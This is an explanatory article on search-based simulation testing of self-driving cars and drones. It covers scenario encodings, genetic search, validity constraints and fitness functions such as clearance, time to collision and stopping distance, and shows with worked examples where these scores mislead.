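# Search-based testing of self-driving cars and drones in simulation: how requirements become scores, and where the scores mislead

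## What is tested, and how a search in simulation works

Search-based testing looks for software failures by treating the search as an optimisation problem. For self-driving cars and drones, a program picks a traffic situation or a flight and runs it in a simulator. A formula then scores how close the vehicle came to breaking a safety requirement, and the program uses that score to choose the next test. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the tester may have a collection of situations in which the vehicle hits someone, leaves its lane or flies too near a wall.

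### The software and its inputs

The simplest target is a driver-assistance system, which handles one part of driving while a human supervises. A lane-keeping assistant turns camera images into steering commands. An automatic emergency brake uses camera or radar readings and either issues a braking command or does nothing. A full driving system tracks other road users, predicts where they are heading, and controls steering, throttle and brakes. It usually relies on several kinds of sensor; Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a list from Alphabet's robotaxi company, opens with the point that cameras alone are not enough. A drone autopilot uses motion-sensor readings, satellite positioning and a planned route to set motor speeds. If the drone can avoid obstacles, it also has a depth camera or a laser scanner, and the software changes the route to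 go around anything in the way.

Whichever of these the tester examines is the system under test. The simulated car or drone that it controls is the ego vehicle.

Engineers can check parts of such software without driving. They give a steering network recorded images that it did not see in training and measure how far its steering angles differ from the recorded ones. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compare this to unit tests of ordinary software, which are useful for catching a badly trained network early. But when the network drives, a small steering error shifts the car slightly, which changes the next image and therefore the next steering angle. Engineers can see whether these errors cancel or accumulate only by running the software where its outputs affect its later inputs, on a road or in a simulator.

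### Why not just drive?

Real roads give the most realistic runs, and far too few of them. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how many miles a demonstration of safety would need. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car gets through one mile without a fatal crash with probability R, it gets through n miles with probability Rⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the car is at least that reliable therefore needs

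n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a single death. For the human fatality rate and 95 percent confidence, that comes to 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the rate itself to within 20 percent, the same fleet would need some 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Fleets have grown since. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Those miles come from a running taxi service, and the company uses them as a check in hindsight; it judges readiness for the road by other methods. The record also gives engineers few faults to fix, because serious crashes are rare. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95 percent drop, which leaves about three. An engineer cannot learn much from three crashes, which may have been someone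 else's fault, and nobody can replay one on a public street with the pedestrian half a second later. Test flights have the same limits, and a failure may destroy the drone.

In a simulator the half second is one number in a file.

### The testing problem in four parts

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco define a search-based testing problem as a tuple, P = (T, D, F, O):

- T is the system under test.
- D is the search domain, the set of scenarios that the search may try. A scenario is one concrete test, written as a list of n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), so D is a subset of ℝⁿ.
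- F is the fitness function. It gives each scenario m scores, F(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)), where m may be 1.
- O is the oracle. It takes the scores and returns a verdict, pass or fail.

The simulator does not appear in the tuple, but it sits inside F. To get F(x), a computer has to build scenario x, let T drive through it, and calculate the scores from the recording. This makes each evaluation slow. It also rules out the usual calculus of optimisation, since nobody has a formula for F to differentiate; the search can only submit a scenario and see what comes back. (The notation assumes that the same x always brings back the same F(x), which is not quite true of real simulators.)

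Their worked example is lane-keeping. The list x describes a road, the score is the greatest distance between the car and the centre line during the run, and the oracle reports a failure when that distance passes a threshold. A higher score therefore means the car is closer to failure. Subtracting the score from the threshold reverses this, so that a lower number means closer to failure and zero is the boundary. Both versions carry the same information, and the examples below use the second.

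The oracle and the score both evaluate a run, but the oracle gives only a pass or a fail. Until the search finds a failure, every run gets the same verdict, so the verdict can't show where to look next. The score guides the search by ranking these safe runs. A run in which the car missed a pedestrian by 30 centimetres is a better starting point for further search than one in which it missed by five metres.

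A score can guide a search well without being a good definition of failure. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues, 2023) tests an emergency brake against a pedestrian who steps into the road from a hidden position. It scores each run by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian and by the car's speed at that moment, and the search looks for scenarios with a small distance and a high speed. A separate function counts a run as a failure only if the distance is zero and the speed is above zero. So if the car stops in time and the pedestrian then walks into its bumper, the distance score is the best the search can achieve, but the car still passes. Even the best-scoring scenarios of a whole search may include no failures, if the brake is good or the search is poor.

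The oracle in the tuple uses only the scores, so it cannot report a failure that no score measures. If F contains only distances to pedestrians, a car can run every red light and still pass. An oracle that reads the full recording can catch such failures, but the scores still won't guide the search toward them.

### Once round the loop

A program first draws a batch of scenarios, perhaps fifty, at random from D. The simulator runs each one and records a trace, which holds the position, heading and speed of every road user at every time step. The fitness function reduces the trace to scores. The program then selects the more promising scenarios and alters them to form the next batch, for example by changing a walking speed or a starting time. These steps repeat until the tester's budget of hours or simulations runs out.

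Implementations differ in the details. The algorithm of Sorokin and colleagues stores every scenario it has run and applies the oracle to all of them at the end, so a failure found in the second round is kept even if later rounds move away from it. In each round, it also replaces some of the weaker scenarios with new random ones to keep the batch from clustering in one part of the domain.

A common way to select and vary scenarios is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland conceived in the late 1960s. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) gives the standard account. The algorithm keeps a population of scenarios and replaces it with a new one each generation. Selection picks the parents, with a bias towards good scores. In tournament selection, for instance, the program draws two scenarios at random and usually takes the better one. Crossover then combines two parents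 by exchanging parts of their lists, so that (26, 81) and (56, 43), for example, become (26, 43) and (56, 81). Mutation occasionally changes a value at random, which brings in numbers that neither parent had. If selection favours the best scenarios too heavily, their descendants take over and the search settles early on one area. With hardly any bias, the search wanders with little guidance from the scores.

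### A toy case: one pedestrian, two numbers

Suppose a car drives towards a spot where a pedestrian will step out from behind a parked van. The car's emergency brake is faulty and never reacts to people who appear from behind vans, so the car keeps its speed and reaches the pedestrian's path exactly 6 seconds into the run. The pedestrian starts 6 metres from the middle of the car's path. The search can vary the time s when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 6 seconds) and the walking speed v (0.5 to 3 metres per second).

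By the time the car arrives, the pedestrian has walked v(6 − s) metres. The car is 2 metres wide, so the sideways gap between the pedestrian and the car's body is

f = |6 − v(6 − s)| − 1.

That gap is the score, and a score below zero means the front of the car hits the pedestrian. Here are three generations of a very small genetic algorithm, with invented scenarios and scores.

| Generation | Scenario | Start s (seconds) | Speed v (m/s) | Invented score (metres) | Where it came from |
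|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | random |
| 1 | B | 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | random |
| 1 | C | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | random |
| 1 | D | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 | random |
| 2 | E | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | start from B, speed from C |
| 2 | F | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | start from C, speed from B, then mutation |
| 3 | G | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | start from E, speed from F |
| 3 | H | 2.0 | 1.3 | −0.2 | copy of F, then mutation |

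In the first generation, B's pedestrian reaches the car's path too late to be hit, and C's has already crossed when the car arrives. B and C have the two lowest scores, so they become the parents. Their children, E and F, both come closer to a collision. F would have scored 0.2 if mutation had left its pedestrian's speed at 1.2, but mutation is random and sometimes makes a test worse. Crossover can do the same. In the third generation, G combines a late start with a slow walk and is worse than either parent. H is a copy of F in which the pedestrian's speed has, by chance, increased, and the car hits the pedestrian.

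### Random testing as the baseline

The search needed eight simulations to find that collision. Random testing, which draws every scenario independently and ignores the scores, would have needed about seven on average. With a brake this bad, collisions occur in about 15 percent of the domain, so almost any method finds one quickly.

The usual test of a search is therefore whether it beats random testing on the same budget. If it doesn't, the score has contributed nothing. How hard random testing is to beat depends on how rare the failures are. If they fill a fraction p of the domain, n random runs find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic with simulations in place of miles. For p = 1 in 10,000, a 95 percent chance takes about 30,000 runs, or three weeks at a minute each. Guidance could reduce that number, provided the scores of safe runs help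 locate the failures.

Random testing can do nearly as well as guided search, even on serious software. McMinn reports an experiment by Nigel Tracey on part of a nuclear reactor's protection system, with about 170 faulty versions of the code. Two guided searches, a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing, each exposed every faulty version, while random search exposed more than 90 percent. In *Search Based Software Engineering*, Harman, McMinn and colleagues advise newcomers to run a random search before a guided one, partly because it shows whether the fitness function works at all and how widely the scores spread.

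### Where the method came from, and the tools

Cohen, a computer scientist at Iowa State University, traces search-based software testing to a 1976 paper by Webb Miller and David Spooner. Bogdan Korel took the idea up again about a decade later. Much of the early work looked for inputs that would make a program execute a particular line of code.

Automated parking was an early application to vehicles. In an experiment that McMinn describes, Oliver Bühler and Joachim Wegener used an evolutionary algorithm to vary the size of the parking space and the car's starting position. They scored each manoeuvre by the smallest distance between the car and the area it must not touch. Of about 900 simulated manoeuvres, more than 25 ended in a collision. Analysis showed that the controller had trouble when the space was some way off and the car started close to an obstacle on one side. It also revealed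 a fault in the simulator, which calculated the car's position too coarsely and so produced false collisions. *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (Bühler and Wegener, 2004) later compared a score based on distance with one based on area for the same problem, and the search converged faster with the area-based score.

Testers rarely write their own simulator. For cars, researchers often use CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, or BeamNG, which is known for its detailed vehicle physics. Car manufacturers also buy commercial products such as Prescan. For drones and other robots, testers often use the open-source simulator Gazebo.

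Connecting a simulator to a driving system and a search algorithm takes a lot of engineering. OpenSBT, the framework behind the emergency-brake example, is designed to reduce that work. It is an open-source Python program that lets users choose the simulator and system under test, scenario, fitness function, pass/fail function and search algorithm. The same pedestrian test can then run in CARLA or Prescan, with different genetic algorithms. Engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO used OpenSBT to compare search algorithms on an emergency brake. After a run, the framework also fits a decision tree to the results to describe the failing region in terms engineers can use, such as "ego speed below 8.33 metres per second".

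The user still has to fill the slots. For the CARLA version of the pedestrian test, Sorokin and colleagues chose three variables: the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 metres per second), the car's speed (1 to 22 metres per second), and the distance between them when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 60 metres). They picked the ranges so that collisions could occur.

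## What the search is allowed to change in a test

A search that varies only the three numbers of the CARLA pedestrian test cannot show how the brake behaves on a bend, or when two people step out together, because no values of those numbers describe either scene.

An encoding is the rule that turns a list of numbers, called genes, into a scenario. It also affects which scenarios the search is likely to reach, because mutation and crossover act on the genes, and a small change to one gene can greatly change the scenario.

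### Roads

In lane-keeping tests, the scenario is often just a flat, empty road in good weather. The most direct way to encode the road is as a list of control points on a map, from which the program draws a smooth curve. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses nine control points and a Catmull–Rom spline, in which the curve between two neighbouring points depends on those two and the next point on either side. The road therefore passes through only the middle seven points, while the outer two shape its ends. Moving one point changes at most two stretches of road in each direction.

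Bézier curves behave differently. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) gives the formula for a curve with four control points, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t P₁ + 3(1 − t)t² P₂ + t³P₃

All four weights are positive between the curve's two ends, so moving any point shifts the whole curve between them, most strongly near that point. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa, 2021) searches over roads made from seven such points.

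Sorokin and colleagues store an angle and a length for each segment of the road. Their mutation turns one segment, and their crossover cuts two roads at the same place and swaps the parts after the cut. They measure every angle from the map's horizontal axis, so when one segment turns, the later ones shift but keep their direction.

A third option is to store the curvature, κ, which is how much the road's heading changes per metre. (A bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 1/50, or 0.02.) This is the Frenet encoding, named after a frame of reference that travels along a curve. It became popular through Frenetic, a road generator that Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Targeting failures with scenario generation*, report was among the best at finding failures in that year's tool competition. To draw the road, a program adds up the curvature to get the heading α, then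 adds up small steps in that direction. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) gives the standard formulas, for a distance s along the road:

α(s) = α₀ + ∫₀ˢ κ(λ) dλ

x(s) = x₀ + ∫₀ˢ cos α(λ) dλ, and the same for y with sine.

Each heading includes all the curvature before it, so a change to one gene carries through to the end of the road.

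### One mutation in two encodings

A straight 120-metre road from (0, 0) to (120, 0) has nine control points in the Catmull–Rom encoding, spaced 20 metres apart from (−20, 0) to (140, 0). In the curvature encoding, it has six genes, one for each 20-metre piece, and all six are zero.

The first change moves the control point at (40, 0) five metres to the left, to (40, 5). The road now bulges to the left, but from the 80-metre mark to its end at (120, 0) it lies exactly where it did before.

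If the third curvature gene of the straight road changes from 0 to 0.02, the road turns left through 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees, over the 20 metres that gene controls. The last 60 metres are still straight but point in the new direction, so the road ends at about (114.7, 27.3), nearly 28 metres from its old end.

The control-point mutation changes the map less than the curvature mutation does, but it changes the drive more. Its bulge makes the car steer left, then right through a bend whose radius tightens to 16 metres, then left again. The curvature mutation adds one gentle bend and leaves the rest of the drive as it was. Curvature seems to me the more natural representation for the search, because a lane-keeping system has to deal with bends, not map coordinates, and a difficult stretch keeps its shape when crossover moves it to another road. However, changing the curvature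 of one stretch also moves the road beyond it, which may then leave the map or cross an earlier stretch.

### Other traffic

A moving vehicle needs at least a starting point, a speed and some manoeuvres. If the search may choose these freely, it can use many of its simulations on vehicles that never come near the ego vehicle. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) avoids this with a grid of nine cells that moves with the ego vehicle, which occupies the middle cell. Each cell is as long as the ego vehicle and as wide as its lane. Each of the other vehicles has a sequence of genes, and each gene gives a target cell and a speed, such as "go to the cell directly in front, at 40 km/h". Mutation replaces one gene, and crossover swaps a whole vehicle between two scenarios.

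The PAFOT experiments tested CARLA's built-in driver with two other vehicles on the road and ran each method ten times. PAFOT produced collisions in 3,981 of 4,945 scenarios (81 percent). AV-Fuzzer, an earlier genetic search over manoeuvres, produced them in 2,438 of 4,327 (56 percent), and random testing in 997 of 4,000 (25 percent). PAFOT also ran more than twice as many local searches around promising scenarios as AV-Fuzzer, so its grid may not account for the whole difference. The grid also has no cell for a car approaching a junction at speed from 60 metres away.

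*scenoRITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, lets the search change almost everything. Each road user has nine genes: an identity number, start point, end point, length, width, height, speed, type (vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian) and whether it moves. Many earlier tools treat a road user as a single gene, so crossover can only move it unchanged from one scenario to another. In scenoRITA, crossover mixes the attributes of two road users and can create one that neither parent scenario contained. The ego vehicle's route also varies between scenarios.

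In Baidu's Apollo driving software, scenoRITA found 1,146 distinct violations, including 62 collisions and 565 unsafe lane changes. AV-Fuzzer found 7, and another tool, AutoFuzz, found 37. This is weak evidence for the encoding, because the search budgets were very unequal. ScenoRITA ran 75,900 scenarios in 240 hours on four maps, using a lightweight simulator that handles many scenarios in parallel. AV-Fuzzer ran 2,651 in 60 hours, and AutoFuzz ran 500 in 5 hours. Per thousand scenarios, AutoFuzz found about 74 distinct violations and scenoRITA about 15, though this rate favors short searches because new kinds of violation come fastest at the start.

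I find the coverage figures more convincing. On a map of San Francisco with 91 junctions, scenoRITA's scenarios passed through all of them and AV-Fuzzer's through none, because it keeps the ego vehicle on one straight lane. scenoRITA sent the car all over its maps, so it also found places where Apollo stopped and never set off again. Huai and colleagues traced this to an error in the map, and Apollo's developers accepted their fix. A search with a fixed route somewhere else could not have found the error. The drawback of this freedom is that on large maps, road users may evolve for many generations before they get near the ego vehicle.

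### Boxes in the way

Drones and ground robots often have to get past stationary obstacles. *AmbieGen* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) presents a search framework for both, as well as for cars. Six numbers describe a box standing on the ground: length, width, height, two coordinates for its centre, and a rotation.

Rotation matters more than one might expect. Suppose a wall 10 metres long and 2 metres thick has its centre 8 metres to the side of a drone's straight path. If the wall makes an angle θ with the path, between 0 and 90 degrees, the gap is

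8 − (5 sin θ + cos θ) metres.

The gap between the wall and the path is 7 metres when the wall is parallel to the path and 3 metres when it is at right angles to it. The gap is smallest, at 2.9 metres, when the wall is at about 79 degrees to the path, because one corner then sticks out furthest towards the path.

This encoding can also describe the same scene in several ways. Rotating a box by 180 degrees or swapping the first two boxes on the list changes nothing in the simulator. But differences in list order can disrupt crossover. If two parents contain the same useful wall at different places on their lists, the child may inherit it twice, with one copy inside the other.

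### Scenarios that make no sense

Every encoding above can produce useless scenarios. For roads, *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023), a report on a yearly contest between test generators, requires that a road not cross itself, have no overly sharp turns, and fit on a map 200 metres square. For drones, boxes must not overlap and must leave a way through. If a drone half a metre wide has to stay 1.5 metres from everything, it cannot use a gap narrower than 3.5 metres. If the boxes leave only such gaps and are too tall to fly over, even a good drone will fail.

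Setting these limits takes some judgement. Blattner, Birchler and colleagues (2024) cap curvature at 0.1 in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, but they know of no clear definition of an overly sharp turn. A loose limit lets the search collect bends that no car could take, while a strict one removes the hardest bends that a good driver could manage, which are the ones most worth testing.

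The simplest way to handle an invalid scenario is to reject it before it reaches the simulator. This saves simulation time, but it gives the search no score to learn from and discards any good parts of the scenario. For example, a road that crosses itself at the far end is rejected even if a bend near its start would make an excellent test.

Repair keeps such a scenario and corrects it. In PAFOT, a vehicle at the front left of the ego vehicle may not jump to the back right, so the program moves it to one of the two neighbouring cells, chosen at random. If scenoRITA's crossover gives a pedestrian a car's speed of 50 km/h, the program draws a new speed between 4.5 and 10.5. *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) describes a version of Frenetic that repairs roads by adjusting their points. Repair lets the search use its simulations on valid tests. But a random repair is an extra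 mutation, and the more often it happens, the less children resemble the parents that were selected for their scores.

A penalty leaves an invalid scenario in the population with a worse score. The search can then pass through invalid roads on its way to valid ones, which helps if a hard but valid road is one mutation away from an invalid one. The size of the penalty is difficult to set. If it is too small, the population fills with invalid scenarios, and a very large penalty has the same effect as rejecting them. OptAngle, a competitor in the 2024 contest, makes validity one of the search's goals, along with failures and variety.

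Klück and colleagues tried preferring valid starting roads without banning invalid ones. Their plain search produced about 10 percent invalid roads. Restarting the search from random roads after every failure, to get more variety, raised this to 16 percent. Preferring valid roads at each restart lowered it to 11 percent. The searches with restarts also found more distinct failures, four and six per run compared with an average of two, but there were only two of these runs, and they had twice as much time.

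### Do valid tests find more failures?

Blattner and colleagues report that about 50 percent of Frenetic's tests were valid. None of the 1,174 roads from their own generator were invalid, but it removes invalid roads before the count. The 2023 contest gives a fairer comparison because it used the same checker for all six tools. The figures below are averages over three-hour runs against BeamNG's built-in driver.

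| Tool | Roads generated | Valid | Valid roads (approx.) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 278.2 | 95.7% | 266 | 43.3 |
| RIGAA | 322.7 | 94.6% | 305 | 30.3 |
| WOGAN | 735.5 | 54.2% | 399 | 22.8 |
| EvoMBT | 294.8 | 100% | 295 | 13.5 |
| RoadSign | 224.3 | 97.9% | 220 | 1.8 |
| Spirale | 428.5 | 79.5% | 341 | 0.8 |

RoadSign's result shows that a high share of valid roads did not guarantee failures. Nearly half of WOGAN's proposed roads were invalid, yet it still delivered the most valid roads. *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (2022) had already argued that the percentage is not very important, because the contest supplies a fast checker and a tool could use it to discard invalid roads before submitting them, scoring 100%. I think that's right, though the percentage does matter when checking is slow or when invalid roads use up simulation time.

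*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports that all three competitors were above 96 percent. One of them, AmbieGenVAE, searches over the inputs of a neural network trained to produce valid roads, so it seldom generates invalid ones.

### Which roads make a car leave its lane

More varied road shapes lead to more varied driving. *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems?* (Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 measures of road variety on more than 97,000 roads. The best measure had a correlation of 0.95 with variety in the car's behaviour, though a car can behave in varied ways without failing.

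In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) studied failures directly. They started from over 32,000 simulated drives by BeamNG's lane-keeping system, on roads from Frenetic, a Frenetic variant and AmbieGen. They took every drive in which the car left its lane and an equal number in which it did not, 6,122 in all, and calculated 19 features of the road and 181 of the car's behaviour for each. They then used instance space analysis to look for the few features that best separate failures from passes. They kept ten and used them to place all the tests on a two-dimensional chart.

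| Feature | Correlation with failure |
|---|---|
| Road: total length | −0.71 |
| Road: area covered by its curves | −0.46 |
| Road: spread of its angles | −0.42 |
| Road: smallest angle | 0.36 |
| Road: largest angle | −0.35 |
| Car: greatest altitude | 0.47 |
| Car: largest steering input | 0.44 |
| Car: smallest steering value | −0.42 |
| Car: spread of steering values | 0.39 |
| Car: spread of stability-control activations | 0.35 |

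The altitude figure is plausible because a car leans when it takes a bend fast, which raises its sensor a little. From the chart, Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that failures go with long straights followed by sharp bends, where the car picks up speed and then cannot turn in time. The car had little trouble on roads with one curve after another. This may also explain why short roads failed more often, since a long road has to wind to fit on a small map. The negative sign for the largest angle is harder to explain this way. The largest angles on failing roads were at about 60 to 80 percent of the range, so perhaps many roads with still larger angles were safe because the car never got up to speed.

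They also trained classifiers to predict failure and tested them on 1,224 drives held back from training. The best, a random forest, had an F1 score (which combines missed failures and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.94 with all ten features, 0.89 with the road features alone and 0.78 with the car's behaviour alone. They present this as a way to pick out critical tests without running them, but the car's behaviour is known only after a run, so the relevant score is the 0.89 from road features alone. That score also depends on the test set, where half the drives fail, compared with about one in ten in the original collection. At the original rate, I estimate that only about half of the roads the classifier flagged would fail.

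If this driver does badly on sharp bends after long straights, some encodings will rarely produce the right roads by chance. For example, if a program draws every curvature value independently and one value in five counts as nearly straight, all ten values in a given run will be nearly straight in about one road in ten million. The encoding of Sorokin and colleagues has a gene for the length of each segment, so a single mutation can stretch a segment into a long straight.

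## Turning clearance, lane-keeping and collision requirements into scores

The search needs a numerical score, so a requirement such as "stay 1.5 metres from obstacles" has to be turned into a formula. Testers usually write the formula by hand, and the same few recur. Each has a unit and a zero point, and each leaves something out. As before, a lower score means closer to a violation, except where a source uses the opposite convention.

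### Distance to obstacles

The minimum clearance is the smallest distance d between the vehicle and any obstacle during a run. Subtracting the required distance gives the score:

f = minₜ d(t) − d_required

The score is in metres, and zero means the vehicle came exactly as close as the requirement allows. If a drone has to stay at least 1.5 metres from everything and the closest it gets is 1.8 metres from a wall, it scores 0.3.

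Testers have to measure the distance from surface to surface. If they measure between centres, no single value marks a collision, because two cars that are each 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide touch at 1.9 metres when they are side by side and at 4.5 metres when they are nose to tail.

A clearance score doesn't account for speed. Every collision has a distance of zero, so a bump in a car park and a motorway crash get the same score. *OpenSBT*'s emergency-brake test therefore scores the car's speed as well. *CCFM* (2026), which presents a generator of dangerous traffic scenarios, measures severity by the relative speed of the two vehicles at impact, so the measure works only when they collide.

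### Distance to the edge of the lane

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has (3.5 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If y(t) is the distance from the centre of the lane to the centre of the car, the score is

f = minₜ (0.8 − |y(t)|)

in metres, and it reaches zero when the side of the car touches the line. Here are two short invented runs, with one reading per second.

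| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, offset (m) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.50 | |
| Run 1, margin (m) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Run 2, offset (m) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.40 | |
| Run 2, margin (m) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.06 |

Run 1 passes and Run 2 fails, although their scores are only 12 centimetres apart.

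The formula assumes that the car points straight along the lane. A car that drifts towards the edge is usually turned a little, so a front corner sticks out. For a car 4.5 metres long at an angle ψ to the lane, the corner is 0.95 cos ψ + 2.25 sin ψ metres from the car's centre point, measured across the lane. At 3 degrees, this distance is 1.07 metres instead of 0.95. If the car in Run 1 was turned outwards by 3 degrees at the fourth second, its corner was already 6 centimetres over the line.

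This score also fails to detect when a car swings from side to side without reaching the edge. And it counts a deliberate lane change as a failure, so it suits a lane-keeping assistant better than a full driving system.

### Time to collision

Time to collision brings in speed. For a car behind another vehicle, it is

TTC = gap / (own speed − speed of the vehicle in front)

as long as the car is the faster of the two. Otherwise the gap is not closing, and the time to collision is infinite. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the measure to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used of its kind.

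Time to collision is measured in seconds and reaches zero at the collision. A requirement should be violated some time before that, so the tester subtracts a threshold, but there is little agreement on what it should be. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark built on generated driving scenarios, takes the smallest time to collision in a run and uses 0.5 seconds as its limit for "unsafe" and 1 second for a near miss. Other work uses 2, 3 or 7 seconds.

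Time to collision is calculated as if both vehicles will keep their current speed and course. If the vehicle in front is about to brake hard, the score doesn't reflect that danger until the braking begins.

### Room to stop

Another way to bring in speed is to compare the free road ahead with the distance the car needs to stop. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, call the difference the safety potential:

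δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the greatest distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything. The stopping distance, d_stop, is how far it would travel under the hardest comfortable braking, which is v²/(2a) at speed v and braking rate a. Li and colleagues apply the formula both along the road and sideways, and score each run by its smallest δ. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) had already defined the same quantity.

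The score δ is in metres, and zero marks the last moment at which comfortable braking can still prevent a collision. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car needs 150 metres to stop with comfortable braking at 3 m/s², but only 56 metres with emergency braking at 8 m/s². If a stationary obstacle is 100 metres ahead, δ is −50 metres, but an emergency stop would still succeed. The search by Li and colleagues therefore reports a violation when the car crashes because it followed too closely or failed to give way, not whenever δ is negative.

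AV-Fuzzer's program may not have used this formula. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which presents a rival tool and refers to AV-Fuzzer's source code, describes the score as only the distance along the road to the other vehicles, ignoring the ego vehicle's physical state. The AV-Fuzzer paper also aims to minimise δ but describes a selection step that favours high scores, so the program presumably reverses the sign somewhere.

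Li and colleagues tested Apollo for ten hours on a simulated motorway and ten in a city. AV-Fuzzer found 13 violations, a method based on reinforcement learning found 5, and random testing found 1. After 200 hours AV-Fuzzer had found 59, but all were variants of the five types it had found in the first 20 hours. The score alone doesn't explain these results, because AV-Fuzzer also searches intensively around near misses and restarts when it gets stuck.

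### The same two metres at two speeds

Suppose one car is rolling towards a parked van at walking pace, 1.4 metres per second. Another car is following a lorry on a motorway, and the car and lorry are both travelling at 30 metres per second. Each car is now 2 metres from the vehicle in front.

| Score at this moment | Car behind the van | Car behind the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2 m | 2 m |
| Time to collision | 1.4 s | infinite |
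| Room to stop, braking at 3 m/s² | 1.7 m | −148 m |
| Gap minus safe following distance | 0.3 m | −28 m |

The gap alone does not distinguish between the two cars, and time to collision ranks them in the wrong order. The motorway driver is in far more danger but gets the best possible score because the gap is not closing.

Room to stop ranks the cases correctly, but only because the table treats the lorry as stationary. On that assumption, a car following at a sensible 60 metres also scores badly, at −90, and most motorway traffic looks dangerous. If the calculation lets the lorry keep moving, the free road is unlimited and the score misses the same danger that time to collision misses. Li and colleagues' definition allows either reading.

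The score in the last row assumes that the driver takes one second to react and that both vehicles then brake equally hard. The motorway car therefore needs a gap of 30 metres. The car behind the van needs 1.4 metres for the reaction and another 0.3 to stop. This score ranks the cars correctly and doesn't penalise ordinary driving, but it depends on the assumed reaction time and braking.

A simpler remedy is time headway, the gap divided by the car's own speed. It is 1.4 seconds behind the van and 0.07 seconds behind the lorry. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares time headway with other measures.

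### Getting there

A car that never sets off can get a perfect score on all these measures. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests the part of Apollo that plans the car's path, and checks for immobility and mission failure as well as collisions. Its 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, traced to 15 root causes.

To score arrival, a tester can measure the distance D still to go when time runs out and subtract it from a tolerance r:

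f = r − D(end)

The score is again in metres. With a tolerance of 2 metres, a car that stops half a metre from its goal scores 1.5, and one that gets stuck 300 metres away scores −298. D should be measured along the road, because a car across a river from its destination may be 20 metres away in a straight line but still have two kilometres to drive.

All successful runs score between 0 and 2, however close they came to getting stuck, so this score gives little guidance to a search that has not yet found a failure. The time remaining at arrival is more useful to such a search, because a car that waited four minutes behind a parked van and then found a way round has less time left than one that drove straight through.

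### From a whole run to one number

A run produces a clearance or a time to collision at every time step, but the search usually needs one score for the whole run. Most of the scores above use the worst value. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) reports the minimum time to collision, the average, and the number of frames in which it is under 3 seconds.

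The choice can change which run looks worst. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 1.5 metres from obstacles, and three invented runs each have one distance reading per second.

| Run | Clearance (m) | Minimum minus 1.5 | Average minus 1.5 | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 1, 6, 6 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1 s |
| B | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 s |
| C | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 5 s |

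Run A is the worst by the minimum, and run C is the worst by time in violation. Run A looks safest by the average, even though it breaks the requirement and run B does not.

Of the three scores, only the minimum has a sign that always shows whether the requirement was met, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it reflects only the worst moment, not how long the danger lasted or whether it came back. The average reflects the whole run, but long safe stretches can hide a brief failure. The average time to collision also becomes infinite if the vehicles draw apart for even one moment, unless the tester sets a cap. Time in violation shows how long a failure lasted, but it is zero for every run that passes, so it can't guide the search to its first failure.

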